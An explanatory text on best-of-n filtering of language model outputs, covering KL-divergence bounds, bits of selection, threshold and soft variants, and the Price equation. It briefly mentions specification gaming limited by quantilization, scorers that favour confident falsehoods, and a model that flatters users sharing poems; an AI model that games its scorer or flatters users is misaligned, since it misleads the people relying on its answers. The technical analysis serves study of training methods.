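# How much selection best-of-n filtering exerts on a line of language models

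## Best-of-n filtering, model lineages and the counting of selection in bits

In best-of-n filtering, a developer draws n outputs from a language model for one prompt, ranks them with a scorer and keeps only the top one. Developers often then train a model on the outputs they kept, so that it produces similar outputs without filtering. Some go on to filter the new model's outputs in turn. This process resembles selective breeding, and the strength of the selection is usually measured in bits.

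Filtering works only because a language model can give many different answers to the same prompt. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In the book's example, after "So long and thanks for" the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. To generate text, a program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Once "all" is in place, "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the model continues with "all the" about 34% of the time (0.44 × 0.77). The same multiplication gives the probability of an output of any length. For a whole paragraph that probability is minuscule, so two runs on one prompt will usually produce different texts, and one of them may be better.

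The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word over a very large body of text. Later training starts from the pretrained model and shifts its probabilities. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model produces outputs, a scorer rewards some of them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. Filtering followed by training is a simpler way to make preferred outputs more likely. The developer picks examples, and the model learns to imitate them.

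### The filtering loop

Lambert calls the loop "rejection sampling" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer first chooses a set of prompts and a scorer. Lambert uses a reward model, a second network that predicts which outputs people would prefer, but the scorer can also be a software test, a classifier or a human reader. The reference model is the model whose outputs are filtered. It produces several outputs for each prompt, the scorer grades them all, and the developer trains the model further on the best ones.

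Best-of-n filtering can keep the best output for each prompt or the best outputs across all prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four outputs for each, with scores from 0.2 to 0.9. Keeping the top output for every prompt leaves five outputs with an average score of 0.76, against 0.51 for all twenty. Keeping the five highest scores overall raises the average to 0.78, but two of those outputs come from one prompt and none from another. Ranking across prompts therefore selects prompts as well as outputs, and the next model trains more on prompts where the old one already scored well.

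Strict best-of-n ranks the outputs for each prompt separately. Threshold filtering keeps every output that scores above a cut-off, so using one cut-off for all prompts can also change the mix of prompts. Threshold filtering works on documents too, which aren't responses to prompts.

The selection differential is the average of a trait among the outputs the developer kept, minus its average before filtering. Here it is 0.76 − 0.51 = 0.25. Transmission is the share of that difference that appears in the model trained on the kept outputs, and it may be less than 100%.

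Best-of-n by itself does not change the model, as Lambert points out, so without the training step it passes nothing on to later models. Some chat services use related techniques in their expensive tiers, which use extra computation for each answer but leave the underlying model unchanged. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a second difference between selecting outputs and updating parameters. Best-of-n can return only what the reference model itself produced, so a behaviour that the model would show once in a billion outputs stays practically out of reach, however good the scorer. A parameter update can make such a behaviour common and carry it over to new prompts.

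Distillation is any training of one model to reproduce the outputs of another model or of a filtering procedure. Distilling a filter moves its effect into the model's parameters. One reason to do this is to save computation, since best-of-n needs n outputs for each answer. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models* (Gui et al., 2024) trains a model to imitate the filtered distribution directly, so that it needs to produce only one output per answer.

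The distilled model can serve as the reference model for another round. A lineage is a series of models, each trained on outputs of the one before, and its founder is the first reference model. The immediate predecessor and the founder are both natural baselines for a model late in a lineage, which may be close to its predecessor but far from the founder.

### Counting in bits

Suppose a scorer ranks every output a model might produce for a prompt, and the developer keeps only the top eighth, meaning the highest-ranked outputs whose probabilities add up to 1/8. The survivors' probabilities must then add up to 1, so each survivor becomes eight times as likely as before, and the probability of every other output drops to zero. An output's selection weight is its probability after filtering divided by its probability before, which here is 8 for every survivor.

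Keeping the top eighth applies 3 bits of selection, because eight is three doublings. Keeping the top half applies 1 bit, and keeping the top thousandth applies about 10. Bits are logarithms, so they add across successive filters. If the developer keeps the top quarter and then the better half of what remains, the weights multiply (4 × 2 = 8) and the bits add (2 + 1 = 3). Mathematicians often prefer natural logarithms, for which the unit is the nat. One nat is 1.44 bits, so the top-eighth filter applies 2.08 nats.

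In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a similar count for optimization in general. The count is the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the count is 2 bits. This works as a grade for a single outcome, but it is awkward for comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one, because even a random pick from eight equally likely outcomes scores 1.09 bits on average without any selection.

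The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) avoids this. It is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the selection weight:

KL(new ‖ reference) = Σ p_new(y) · log [ p_new(y) / p_reference(y) ]

where the sum runs over all outputs y. If the filter does nothing, every weight is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0. If the filter keeps the top eighth, every surviving output has a weight of 8 and the average is 3 bits. Another way to read the number is as evidence. Someone who sees one output and wonders which of the two models produced it gets, on average, that many bits in favour of the filtered model when the filtered model is indeed the source.

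The order of the two distributions matters. The filter gives zero probability to seven-eighths of what the reference model produces, so the divergence of the reference distribution from the filtered one is infinite. The baseline also matters, because 3 bits of selection for politeness will produce quite different models from a rude baseline and a courteous one.

### Three quantities that share a name

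People use "bits of selection" to mean the largest selection weight any output can receive, the KL divergence, or the amount of information a scorer adds to a dataset. These are easy to confuse because all three are measured in bits and grow with n.

Under best-of-n, the largest selection weight can't exceed n, or log₂ n bits. To be selected, an output has to be among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single draw. Best-of-8 therefore has a limit of 3 bits, the same as the top-eighth filter.

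This is the number to use for worst cases. If the reference model gives a dangerous answer once in a million outputs, choosing among eight outputs can make that answer no more common than eight in a million, however bad the scorer is. Jessica Taylor's safety proposal, the quantilizer, relies on the same property. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that a quantilizer imitates only the top fraction q of a set of demonstrations, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the demonstrations. That limits how far the system can exploit a mistake in the score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that log n is also a ceiling on the Rényi divergences of best-of-n, a family of measures that put increasing emphasis on the largest weights.

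The KL divergence measures the average shift per prompt. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n−1)/n nats, which comes to 1.74 bits for best-of-8, well below the 3 bits for the top-eighth filter. The two filters take about the same compute, since a developer has to draw eight outputs on average to get one from the top eighth. But best-of-8 is less strict, because all eight draws miss the top eighth about 34% of the time, and it then selects a lower-ranked output. An output in the middle of the ranking keeps a selection weight of 1/16, whereas the top-eighth filter would remove it.

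The KL divergence measures how far a model's outputs have moved overall. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for keeping it small, which is that a small divergence implies that the capabilities of the reference model have largely survived. But the divergence is an average, so a shift of 0.03 bits per prompt could be a slight change on every prompt or a change of 3 bits on one prompt in a hundred.

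The information from the scorer is counted over the whole dataset. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that choosing one of N candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits about whatever did the choosing. Its candidates are trained models, but the argument also holds for outputs. With best-of-8 on 10,000 prompts, the record of which outputs won can therefore hold up to 30,000 bits about the scorer. The next model normally trains only on the winners, and without the losers for comparison the limit falls to the average shift times the number of prompts, or about 17,400 bits. The form of the score can also limit the information. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) notes that a verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit and a rating from 1 to 10 about 3.3.

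This total limits how complicated a lesson about the scorer the data can hold. Thirty thousand bits can encode many separate preferences, while a dozen can encode hardly any. The data may hold far less information than the total allows. For example, if a scorer always picks the shortest output, anyone who has spotted the rule can predict the remaining choices, so those choices add no information, although they still add training examples that push the model in the same direction.

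None of these numbers measures improvement. Mao and colleagues note about their own bound that a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. A scorer can also apply thousands of bits of selection to outputs that hardly differ.

They trained a version of the open model OLMo-2 on arithmetic problems with rewards decided by coin toss, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were correct. In the best of 16 runs, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80%. The average gain was only 4.5 percentage points, and picking the best of 16 runs is itself up to 4 bits of selection. Even so, the model changed a great deal in that run, so the amount of information a scorer provides doesn't limit how much training can change a model's behaviour.

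Outputs also differ from dispositions. A disposition is a lasting tendency to behave in some way across many prompts, including prompts that nobody filtered. Suppose a developer filters answers to medical questions using a scorer that gives higher scores to answers that admit uncertainty. The KL divergence measures the size of the shift on the medical questions, but it doesn't show whether the next model will also admit uncertainty about tax law, or whether the habit will last through further training. Those outcomes depend on how the model generalises from the examples it receives, so a filter with a modest count in bits might have a narrow effect or a broad one.

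## How far one round of best-of-n moves a model's outputs

The shift that best-of-n causes can be worked out from ranks alone, because the winner depends only on the order in which the scorer puts the draws. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) lists this among the method's advantages, since stretching or squeezing the scores makes no difference as long as their order stays the same. Using ranks avoids having to compare the filtered and unfiltered distributions text by text, which is impossible because nobody can list all the texts a language model might produce for a prompt.

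### Deriving the formula

Each output has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a fresh output from the reference model would score lower. An output with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the model's outputs. We assume for now that each output is very unlikely and that no two have the same score, so that ranks run smoothly from 0 to 1. The rank of a random output is then equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, since 10% of outputs lie in the top 10%, 1% in the top 1% and so on.

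Best-of-n draws n ranks and keeps the highest. The highest is below u only when all n ranks are below u, which happens with probability uⁿ. With 16 draws, the winner comes from the bottom half of the ranking once in 65,536 tries. The probability density of the winner's rank is the derivative of uⁿ, which is n·u^(n−1). A single random draw has a density of 1 at every rank, so n·u^(n−1) is also the selection weight of an output at rank u. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves the same expression for much more general sets of outputs.

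Best-of-16 multiplies the probability of an output at the very top of the ranking by 16 and that of an output in the middle by 1/2,048. The multiplier is 1 at a rank of about 0.83, so the filter makes the top 17% of outputs more likely and all the others less likely.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this weight among the winners:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du

The logarithm splits into log n, which is the same for every winner, and (n−1)·log u. Integration by parts gives the average of log u among the winners:

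∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du = [ uⁿ·log u ]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du = 0 − 1/n

Multiplying this by n−1 and adding log n gives the result:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The shift would be log n if every winner had the maximum weight of n. Winners that fall short of the top have lower weights, which reduces the shift by (n−1)/n, always less than 1 nat.

| n | Shift in nats | Shift in bits | Bits for keeping the top 1/n instead |
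|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 2 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 4 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 6 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 6.56 | 8 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 8.56 | 10 |

Doubling n adds less than one bit to the shift, so large shifts require many draws per prompt. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao point out that a shift of 10 nats, or 14.4 bits, would take about 60,000.

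### From exact value to upper bound

For several years researchers treated the formula as exact. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which filtered model-written summaries with n as high as 2,048, did so in a footnote. Hilton and Gao also called the formula exact, but only for distributions without point masses, where no single output has a probability above zero. Language models don't meet that condition, because every text they can produce has a nonzero probability.

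In a paper first posted in January 2024, Beirami and colleagues proved that for language models the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs and a scorer that rates one higher. Best-of-n selects the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. With 4 draws, the better output's probability rises from 1/2 to 15/16, a shift of 0.66 bits, while the formula gives 0.92. The shift can't exceed 1 bit, because the better output's probability can at most double. It is already just under 1 bit with 16 draws, but the formula gives 2.65 bits for 16 draws and 8.56 for 1,024.

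The general proof uses the same idea. Each output occupies a band of ranks as wide as its probability. If the band runs from a to b, best-of-n selects that output with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, and its selection weight is the average of n·u^(n−1) over the band. The smooth calculation gives the top of the band a higher weight than the bottom, but a single output has only one weight. Averaging the weights within a band can only lower the KL divergence, and the reductions across all bands add up to the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence.

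Papers that used the formula as an exact value therefore overstated how far best-of-n had moved their models. This put best-of-n at a disadvantage in comparisons with reinforcement learning.

### When the bound is close and when it is far off

The gap is small when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is at most 2n(n−1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the most likely output, so the formula is nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1. If no output has a probability above one in a million, best-of-16 falls short of the formula by at most 0.0005 nats.

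For best-of-1,024, the same δ guarantees only that the gap is below 2.1 nats, but this bound is conservative. In the paper's examples with equally likely outputs, the formula stayed close to the true value as long as n was well below the number of outputs.

Answers of a paragraph or more usually meet the condition easily, but short factual answers often don't. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, on prompts that included "What is the capital of France?" For prompts like this, which allow little variety in the answers, the formula's value was already well above their tighter estimates at about 20 draws.

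The shift is also at most log(1/ε), whatever the value of n, where ε is the best output's probability under the reference model. Selection weights rise with rank, so no output has a larger weight than the best one, and its weight can't exceed 1/ε because its final probability can't exceed 1. If the best answer already appears in a quarter of outputs, best-of-n shifts the outputs by at most 2 bits, and it comes close to that limit once n is well above 4.

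The shift can approach its ceiling unevenly as n grows. In another of the paper's examples, a model has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. The shift levels off near 2 bits once the filter reliably picks the best of the four common outputs. It stays there until n approaches 10,000, then climbs towards 13.3 bits as the rare output starts to appear among the draws. Raising n from 100 to 1,000 therefore adds little to the shift, and most of the increase comes between 1,000 and 100,000.

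A developer can check for this problem by looking up the reference model's probability p for each winning output. The average of log[(1 − (1−p)ⁿ)/p] over winners is an upper bound on the shift, although it is up to 1 nat too high when every output is rare. Beirami and colleagues also propose a closer estimate that uses the same probability. They conjecture that its average is never below the true shift, and found no exception in tens of thousands of random trials.

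### Ties, continuous outputs and other distances

The proof by Beirami and colleagues assumes a finite set of outputs and a scorer that never gives two of them the same score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) drops both assumptions. Its argument uses the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that passing two distributions through the same process can't increase the KL divergence between them.

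Imagine a machine that takes a rank and returns an output with that rank. If the input is a random number between 0 and 1, the machine reproduces the reference model. If the input is the largest of n random numbers, it reproduces best-of-n. These two kinds of input differ by exactly log n − (n−1)/n nats, so the outputs can't differ by more. (Mroueh works with exponentially distributed random numbers, which a change of variable turns into ranks.)

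When several outputs share a score, the machine picks among them in proportion to their reference probabilities, as best-of-n does when it breaks ties at random. The bound is exact if the output determines the rank, which requires a continuous range of scores and a different score for every output. The argument also covers models that generate images and other continuous outputs.

The data processing inequality holds for many other measures of distance, and Mroueh derives a bound for each of the following.

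| Measure | Meaning | Bound for best-of-n | Value at n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Share of the probability that moves to other outputs | (1/n)^(1/(n−1)) − (1/n)^(n/(n−1)) | 0.78 |
| Chi-squared | Average selection weight among winners, minus 1 | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 7.26 |
| Hellinger | Distance on a scale from 0 to 2, based on square roots of probabilities | 2(1−√n)²/(n+1) | 1.06 |
| Reversed KL | KL divergence of the reference model from the filtered distribution | n − 1 − log n | 12.2 nats |
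| Rényi, order α | Like KL for α near 1, with more emphasis on large weights as α grows | log[nᵅ/(α(n−1)+1)]/(α−1) | 2.11 nats for α = 2 |

Total variation is easy to picture, but it quickly approaches its maximum of 1 as n grows. It is 0.78 for best-of-16 and 0.99 for best-of-1,024, so it hardly distinguishes a strong filter from a much stronger one.

The reversed KL divergence grows almost in proportion to n, because best-of-n nearly eliminates low-ranked outputs that the reference model often produces. For best-of-16, it is 17.6 bits, compared with 2.65 bits in the usual order. Published figures for "the KL divergence" are therefore comparable only if they use the same order.

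### Threshold filtering

The shift from threshold filtering is easier to calculate. As with the top-eighth filter, keeping a fraction q of the reference model's outputs shifts the distribution by exactly log(1/q), whether or not there are ties and however likely the individual outputs are.

Keeping the top 1/n therefore moves the model's outputs by log n nats, which is (n−1)/n nats more than the best-of-n formula gives. The difference is 0.72 bits at n = 2 and approaches 1.44 bits as n grows. It persists at large n because the chance that every draw misses the top 1/n approaches about 37%, not zero.

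One way to apply a threshold is to keep drawing until an output passes, which takes 1/q draws on average if each output passes with probability q. Beirami and colleagues compare this with best-of-n by win rate, the chance that a filtered output outscores a fresh one from the reference model. The win rate of best-of-n is at most n/(n+1), because the fresh output is as likely as each of the n candidates to score highest. The threshold method's win rate is 1 − q/2.

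At a shift of 2.65 bits, best-of-16 has a win rate of 94.1% and a threshold has a win rate of 92.0%, but the threshold needs only 6.3 draws on average instead of 16. Best-of-n is therefore better for staying close to the reference model, and a threshold is better for getting high scores from limited compute.

A developer can also estimate the shift from the number of draws, without knowing any of the model's probabilities. If the first output to pass was draw number M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate of log(1/q) in nats. The estimate is zero if the first draw passes and 1.83 nats if the fourth is the first to pass. Single estimates are noisy, but a developer can average them over many prompts.

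### Scorers that only pass or fail

Many scorers, such as software tests and answer keys, only pass or fail an output. Best-of-n then picks at random among the draws that pass, or among all of them if none does. It doesn't favour one passing output over another, so all the passing outputs count as a single output whose probability is the pass rate p. As with a likely best output, the shift can't exceed log(1/p). If the model passes 90% of the time, the limit is 0.15 bits, however many outputs the developer draws.

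A low pass rate raises the limit but makes it harder to reach. At a pass rate of 1%, the limit is 6.64 bits, but 16 draws include a pass only 15% of the time, and the actual shift is 0.39 bits. With 16 draws, the shift peaks at 2.17 bits, at a pass rate of around 15%, so a pass/fail scorer never applies the full 2.65 bits of best-of-16. The shift is very small on prompts that the model almost always or almost never gets right. In a lineage that improves from round to round, pass rates rise and the limit falls.

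These figures assume that the developer keeps one output for every prompt, even if all the draws fail. If the developer instead drops the prompts where every draw fails, each remaining prompt keeps a random passing output. This is threshold filtering, and it produces a shift of exactly log(1/p) on every remaining prompt, where p is the pass rate. For prompts with a pass rate of 1%, 16 draws would leave 15% of them in the training data, each with a shift of 6.64 bits. Drawing more outputs would keep more prompts without increasing the shift on any of them. How the developer handles failures can therefore matter more than n.

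### Soft best-of-n and imperfect scorers

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a gentler method. The developer draws n outputs as before, but picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(score/λ), where λ is a temperature. When λ is close to zero, the top output is nearly always picked, as in ordinary best-of-n, and as λ grows very large, the choice becomes nearly uniform, with almost no selection. Between these extremes, the size of a score difference matters. At λ = 1, an output that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked.

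As n grows, the output distribution of soft best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution, which multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the total to 1. This is a natural target because no other distribution has a higher average score for the same KL divergence from the reference. For scores between 0 and 1, the tilted distribution's KL divergence from soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n nats. By this bound, a divergence below 0.1 nats is guaranteed with 14 draws at λ = 0.5 and with about 55,000 at λ = 0.1.

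*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far soft best-of-n moves from the reference model. For scores between 0 and R, the shift is at most log[n/(1 + (n−1)e^(−R/λ))] nats. This bound approaches log n as λ approaches zero, which is slightly looser than the formula for ordinary best-of-n, and it approaches R/λ as n grows.

The bound uses only the range of the scores. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that soft best-of-n never moves further from the reference model than the tilted distribution does. Their limit depends on how often the reference model already produces high-scoring outputs. If it produces them often, the tilted distribution is close to the reference model and the shift must be small. The limit for pass/fail scorers is a special case, because as λ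 approaches zero the tilted distribution becomes the reference model restricted to outputs that pass.

Phan and colleagues also show how to estimate the shift from the scores alone. For each set of n draws, the developer subtracts the entropy of the selection probabilities (a measure of how evenly they spread over the draws) from log n, then averages the results over many sets. For four draws with selection probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits, so the result is 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 bits. The average is never below the true shift, and it exceeds the tilted distribution's divergence by less than 1 bit.

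A variant in *ExpBoN* (2026) adds random noise to each score and keeps the draw with the highest total. The resulting shift is at most log n nats and at most Δ²/(2λ²) nats, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores and λ again sets the strictness. If λ equals Δ, the shift is at most half a nat, however many draws are made.

None of these limits depends on whether the scorer is right. A scorer that consistently ranks bad answers above good ones can move a model as far as one that ranks them correctly. A scorer that assigned scores at random would apply no selection, because the winner would be a random draw. Errors matter more as n grows, because a larger set of draws is more likely to include an output that the scorer scores far too high.

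Aminian and colleagues make this precise with a measure of scorer error that depends on how strict the selection is. It ranges from the mean squared error for very soft selection to the largest squared error on any output for strict best-of-n. Their guarantee for strict best-of-n therefore depends on the scorer's worst mistake, while the guarantee for soft best-of-n depends on a milder average and includes a penalty for not always taking the top draw. With a perfect scorer, only the penalty remains, so strict best-of-n has the better guarantee. Soft best-of-n can have the better guarantee when the scorer's worst errors are much larger than its typical errors.

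They also tested the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 on prompts from a dataset designed to expose unsafe answers. They selected answers with a strong reward model and a weaker one, and a separate language model judged the selected answers. With the weaker reward model, the judged quality fell when n was large, and soft selection reduced the decline. The experiment covers one small model and relies on a machine judge, so it gives little evidence of how large the effect is elsewhere. But it shows that extra draws can apply more selection and produce worse answers.

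## From bits of selection to a change in average behaviour

A shift of 2.65 bits could make answers politer, longer, or different in ways no reader would notice. The effect on a trait depends on how that trait varies with the score. An equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection gives the relationship exactly.

### The Price equation

Take a trait that people can measure on a single output, such as its length or the number of errors in it. After filtering, each output counts in proportion to its selection weight w, so the new average of the trait z is the average of w·z over the reference model's outputs. The weights themselves average 1, because the probabilities still add up to 1 after filtering. The change in the trait is therefore

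average(w·z) − average(w) · average(z) = Cov(w, z)

The covariance is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to have higher weights, negative if they tend to have lower ones, and zero if there is no such tendency. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* points out that this covariance is the same quantity as the selection differential.

A model trained on the kept outputs won't reproduce them perfectly, so the full equation has a second term:

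change in the average = Cov(w, z) + average(w·Δz)

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives this equation for parents and offspring, where w is a parent's relative contribution to the next generation and Δz is the difference between the offspring and the parent. In a filtered lineage, the parents are the reference model's outputs and the offspring are the next model's outputs. The second term, the transmission term, is the next model's average minus the kept outputs' average. Suppose the kept outputs average 10 words shorter than the unfiltered ones, but the next model's outputs average only 6 words shorter. The covariance is then −10 words and the transmission term is +4 words. Transmission, the share of the selection differential that appears in the next model's average, is 60%.

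The equation follows from definitions alone, so it holds for any filter and any training method but can't predict what training will do. Critics have compared it to the joke that a football team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that, and that the equation is useful because it defines selection in general terms. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, also treats the equation as a rearranged definition, and uses it to write learning algorithms and natural selection in a common form.

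The transmission term can outweigh selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) applies the equation to lineages of AI systems that design their own successors and shows that average fitness is certain to rise only if mutation rates are very low.

For best-of-n, the selection weight of an output at rank u is n·u^(n−1), so the change from filtering is

Cov(n·u^(n−1), z) = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · z(u) du − average(z)

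where z(u) is the average trait among outputs at rank u. If z(u) is the same at every rank, the trait doesn't change, whatever the value of n.

More selection can reverse or create an effect. For example, a scorer might prefer long answers when the clearest answers are of medium length. If clarity follows the curve 4u(1−u), it is 1 in the middle of the scorer's ranking and 0 at both ends. Average clarity is 0.67 before filtering, and best-of-2 leaves it unchanged because it shifts weight from the bottom half of the ranking to mirrored positions in the top half, where clarity is the same. Best-of-16 takes nearly all its winners from the top end, and average clarity falls to 0.21.

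Before training, a developer can measure the selection differential of any trait, even one the scorer ignores, so only the transmission term is unknown.

### Normally distributed scores

If the scores of a model's outputs for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the selection differential of the score is the expected maximum of n random draws from that distribution. There is no simple formula for this maximum, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* computes it by numerical integration. The table gives the results in standard deviations, next to a theoretical upper bound.

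| n | Average gain in score | Ceiling, √(2·KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Going from 10 draws to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations to the gain, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 0.73. Doubling the gain takes about four times as many bits. For example, best-of-4 gains 1.03 standard deviations with a shift of 0.92 bits, while best-of-32 gains 2.07 with 3.60 bits.

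Mroueh proves that if scores follow a normal distribution, a shift of KL nats can raise the average score by at most √(2·KL) standard deviations. This ceiling applies to every way of changing the model, including reinforcement learning. It extends to other distributions whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, with a suitable measure of spread in place of the standard deviation. Heavier tails raise the ceiling, in some cases by an amount proportional to the KL divergence. Reward models usually have no built-in maximum score, so a developer has to check the tails before relying on the √(2·KL) limit.

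For the values of n in the table, best-of-n reaches 91% to 94% of the ceiling. It falls short because part of the shift narrows the spread of scores instead of raising their average. The tilted distribution, which soft best-of-n approaches as n grows, moves the bell curve upwards without changing its shape. It would gain the same 1.77 standard deviations as best-of-16 with a shift of 2.25 bits instead of 2.65. Threshold filtering does worse than either, gaining 1.52 standard deviations at 2.65 bits.

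The ceiling applies to any trait, whether or not the scorer measures it, so it limits a filter's side effects as well as its intended effects. If politeness follows a normal distribution among a model's answers to a prompt, best-of-16 can't move its average by more than 1.92 standard deviations in either direction, even if the scorer grades something else.

### Behaviours that an output either shows or doesn't

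For a yes/no behaviour, the average is the share p of outputs that show it. Filtering multiplies p by the average selection weight of those outputs.

The share rises most if every output with the behaviour outranks every output without it. The winner then lacks the behaviour only if all n draws lack it, so the share rises to 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. If the scorer ranks every output with the behaviour below every output without it, the winner shows the behaviour only when all n draws do, and the share falls to pⁿ. The table gives both results for best-of-16 and the shift any filter would need to make the behaviour universal or eliminate it.

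| Share before | After, if favoured | After, if disfavoured | Bits to make it universal | Bits to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1 in 10⁴⁸ | 9.97 | 0.0014 |
| 1% | 14.9% | 1 in 10³² | 6.64 | 0.0145 |
| 10% | 81.5% | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 99.998% | 0.0015% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | almost 100% | 18.5% | 0.15 | 3.32 |

Removing a behaviour that appears in 1% of outputs therefore takes only 0.0145 bits, while making it universal takes about 460 times as much. The other 99% of outputs are already acceptable, so their probabilities only have to rise by about 1% to replace the faulty ones. To make the behaviour universal, a filter has to raise the probabilities of the few outputs that show it a hundredfold, and it can do this only if they turn up among the draws.

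The number of draws follows the same pattern. Two draws per prompt are enough to cut a fault that the scorer can detect from 1% to 0.01%. Raising a favoured behaviour from 1% to 99% takes 459 draws, and raising one from 0.1% to 50% takes 693. Filtering therefore needs few draws to remove such faults, but many to make a behaviour common when the reference model rarely shows it.

Dropping the prompts where the behaviour never appears still leaves a training set in which every example shows the behaviour. At a starting share of 0.1%, however, each example takes 1,000 draws on average, and the remaining prompts may be unusual.

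How well a few draws remove faults depends on how well the scorer recognises them. Suppose a scorer catches nine out of ten faulty outputs and treats the rest as sound. A fault that appears in 1% of outputs falls to about 0.1%, and more draws don't reduce it further. If the undetected faults also score higher than sound answers, as a confident falsehood might, best-of-16 can raise them from 0.1% to 1.6% of outputs, which is more than the 1% before filtering.

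The calculation also describes the training data rather than the next model, which can acquire a trait even after filtering has removed every visible sign of it from the data.

### From the score to the disposition

The first table shows gains in the score. The change in a model's disposition can be smaller for three reasons: the score may correlate only weakly with the trait, the samples for a prompt may not differ in the trait, and training may pass on only part of the difference.

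Plant and animal breeders have long had to select on imperfect estimates because they can't observe genes directly. According to *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection*, the response to selection is the product of the selection intensity, the accuracy (the correlation between the true value and the estimate) and the standard deviation of the true value. For best-of-n with a normally distributed score, the intensity is the gain from the first table. Best-of-16 with a scorer that correlates 0.5 with the trait therefore raises the trait by 0.88 standard deviations, half of the 1.77 with a perfect scorer.

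*Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes* attributes this rule to the statistician William Cochran and states that it strictly applies only within one population with a uniform correlation. Each prompt in effect has its own population of outputs. A scorer that is accurate for arithmetic may be useless for poetry, and a single correlation for the whole dataset can hide that difference. The rule also assumes that the trait increases linearly with the score, which is not true of a trait like clarity in the earlier example.

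Another approach is to assume a limit on the scorer's errors. Mroueh shows that if the score never differs from the true value by more than ε, the true gain differs from the gain in score by at most 2ε times the total variation distance, which is at most 0.78 for best-of-16. With errors of up to half a standard deviation, a gain of 1.77 in score therefore guarantees a true gain of at least 0.99. However, few developers can promise that their scorer's errors stay within such a limit.

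Selecting on a score that is moderately correlated with a trait can raise the trait's average, even though it seldom picks the output that is best on the trait. In simulations from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* with a correlation of 0.25, the highest-scoring of 16 draws was also the highest on the trait only 13% of the time, about twice the rate of a random pick. The winners' average on the trait would still rise by 0.44 standard deviations. For the highest-scoring draw to be the best on the trait half the time, the correlation would have to be 0.83 with 16 draws and 0.91 with 100.

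#### Traits that every sample shares

Best-of-n chooses among outputs for the same prompt, so it can't act on a trait that all of them share. Gardner describes how biologists split the covariance between a trait and fitness into a part between groups and a part within groups. If the groups are prompts, the part between them is zero, because best-of-n keeps one output per prompt and the weights for each prompt average 1. The filter can therefore act only on variation within prompts.

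Suppose two models each flatter the user in 1% of their outputs. The first does so at random, on any prompt. The second does so every time a user shares a poem, and poems make up 1% of prompts. Best-of-16 with a good scorer almost eliminates flattery from the first model's outputs but leaves the second model's rate at 1%, because all 16 samples for a poem flatter the user and the filter has no honest reply to choose. A single score cut-off across all prompts would remove the poems from the training data, but the next model would then have no examples of an honest reply to a poem.

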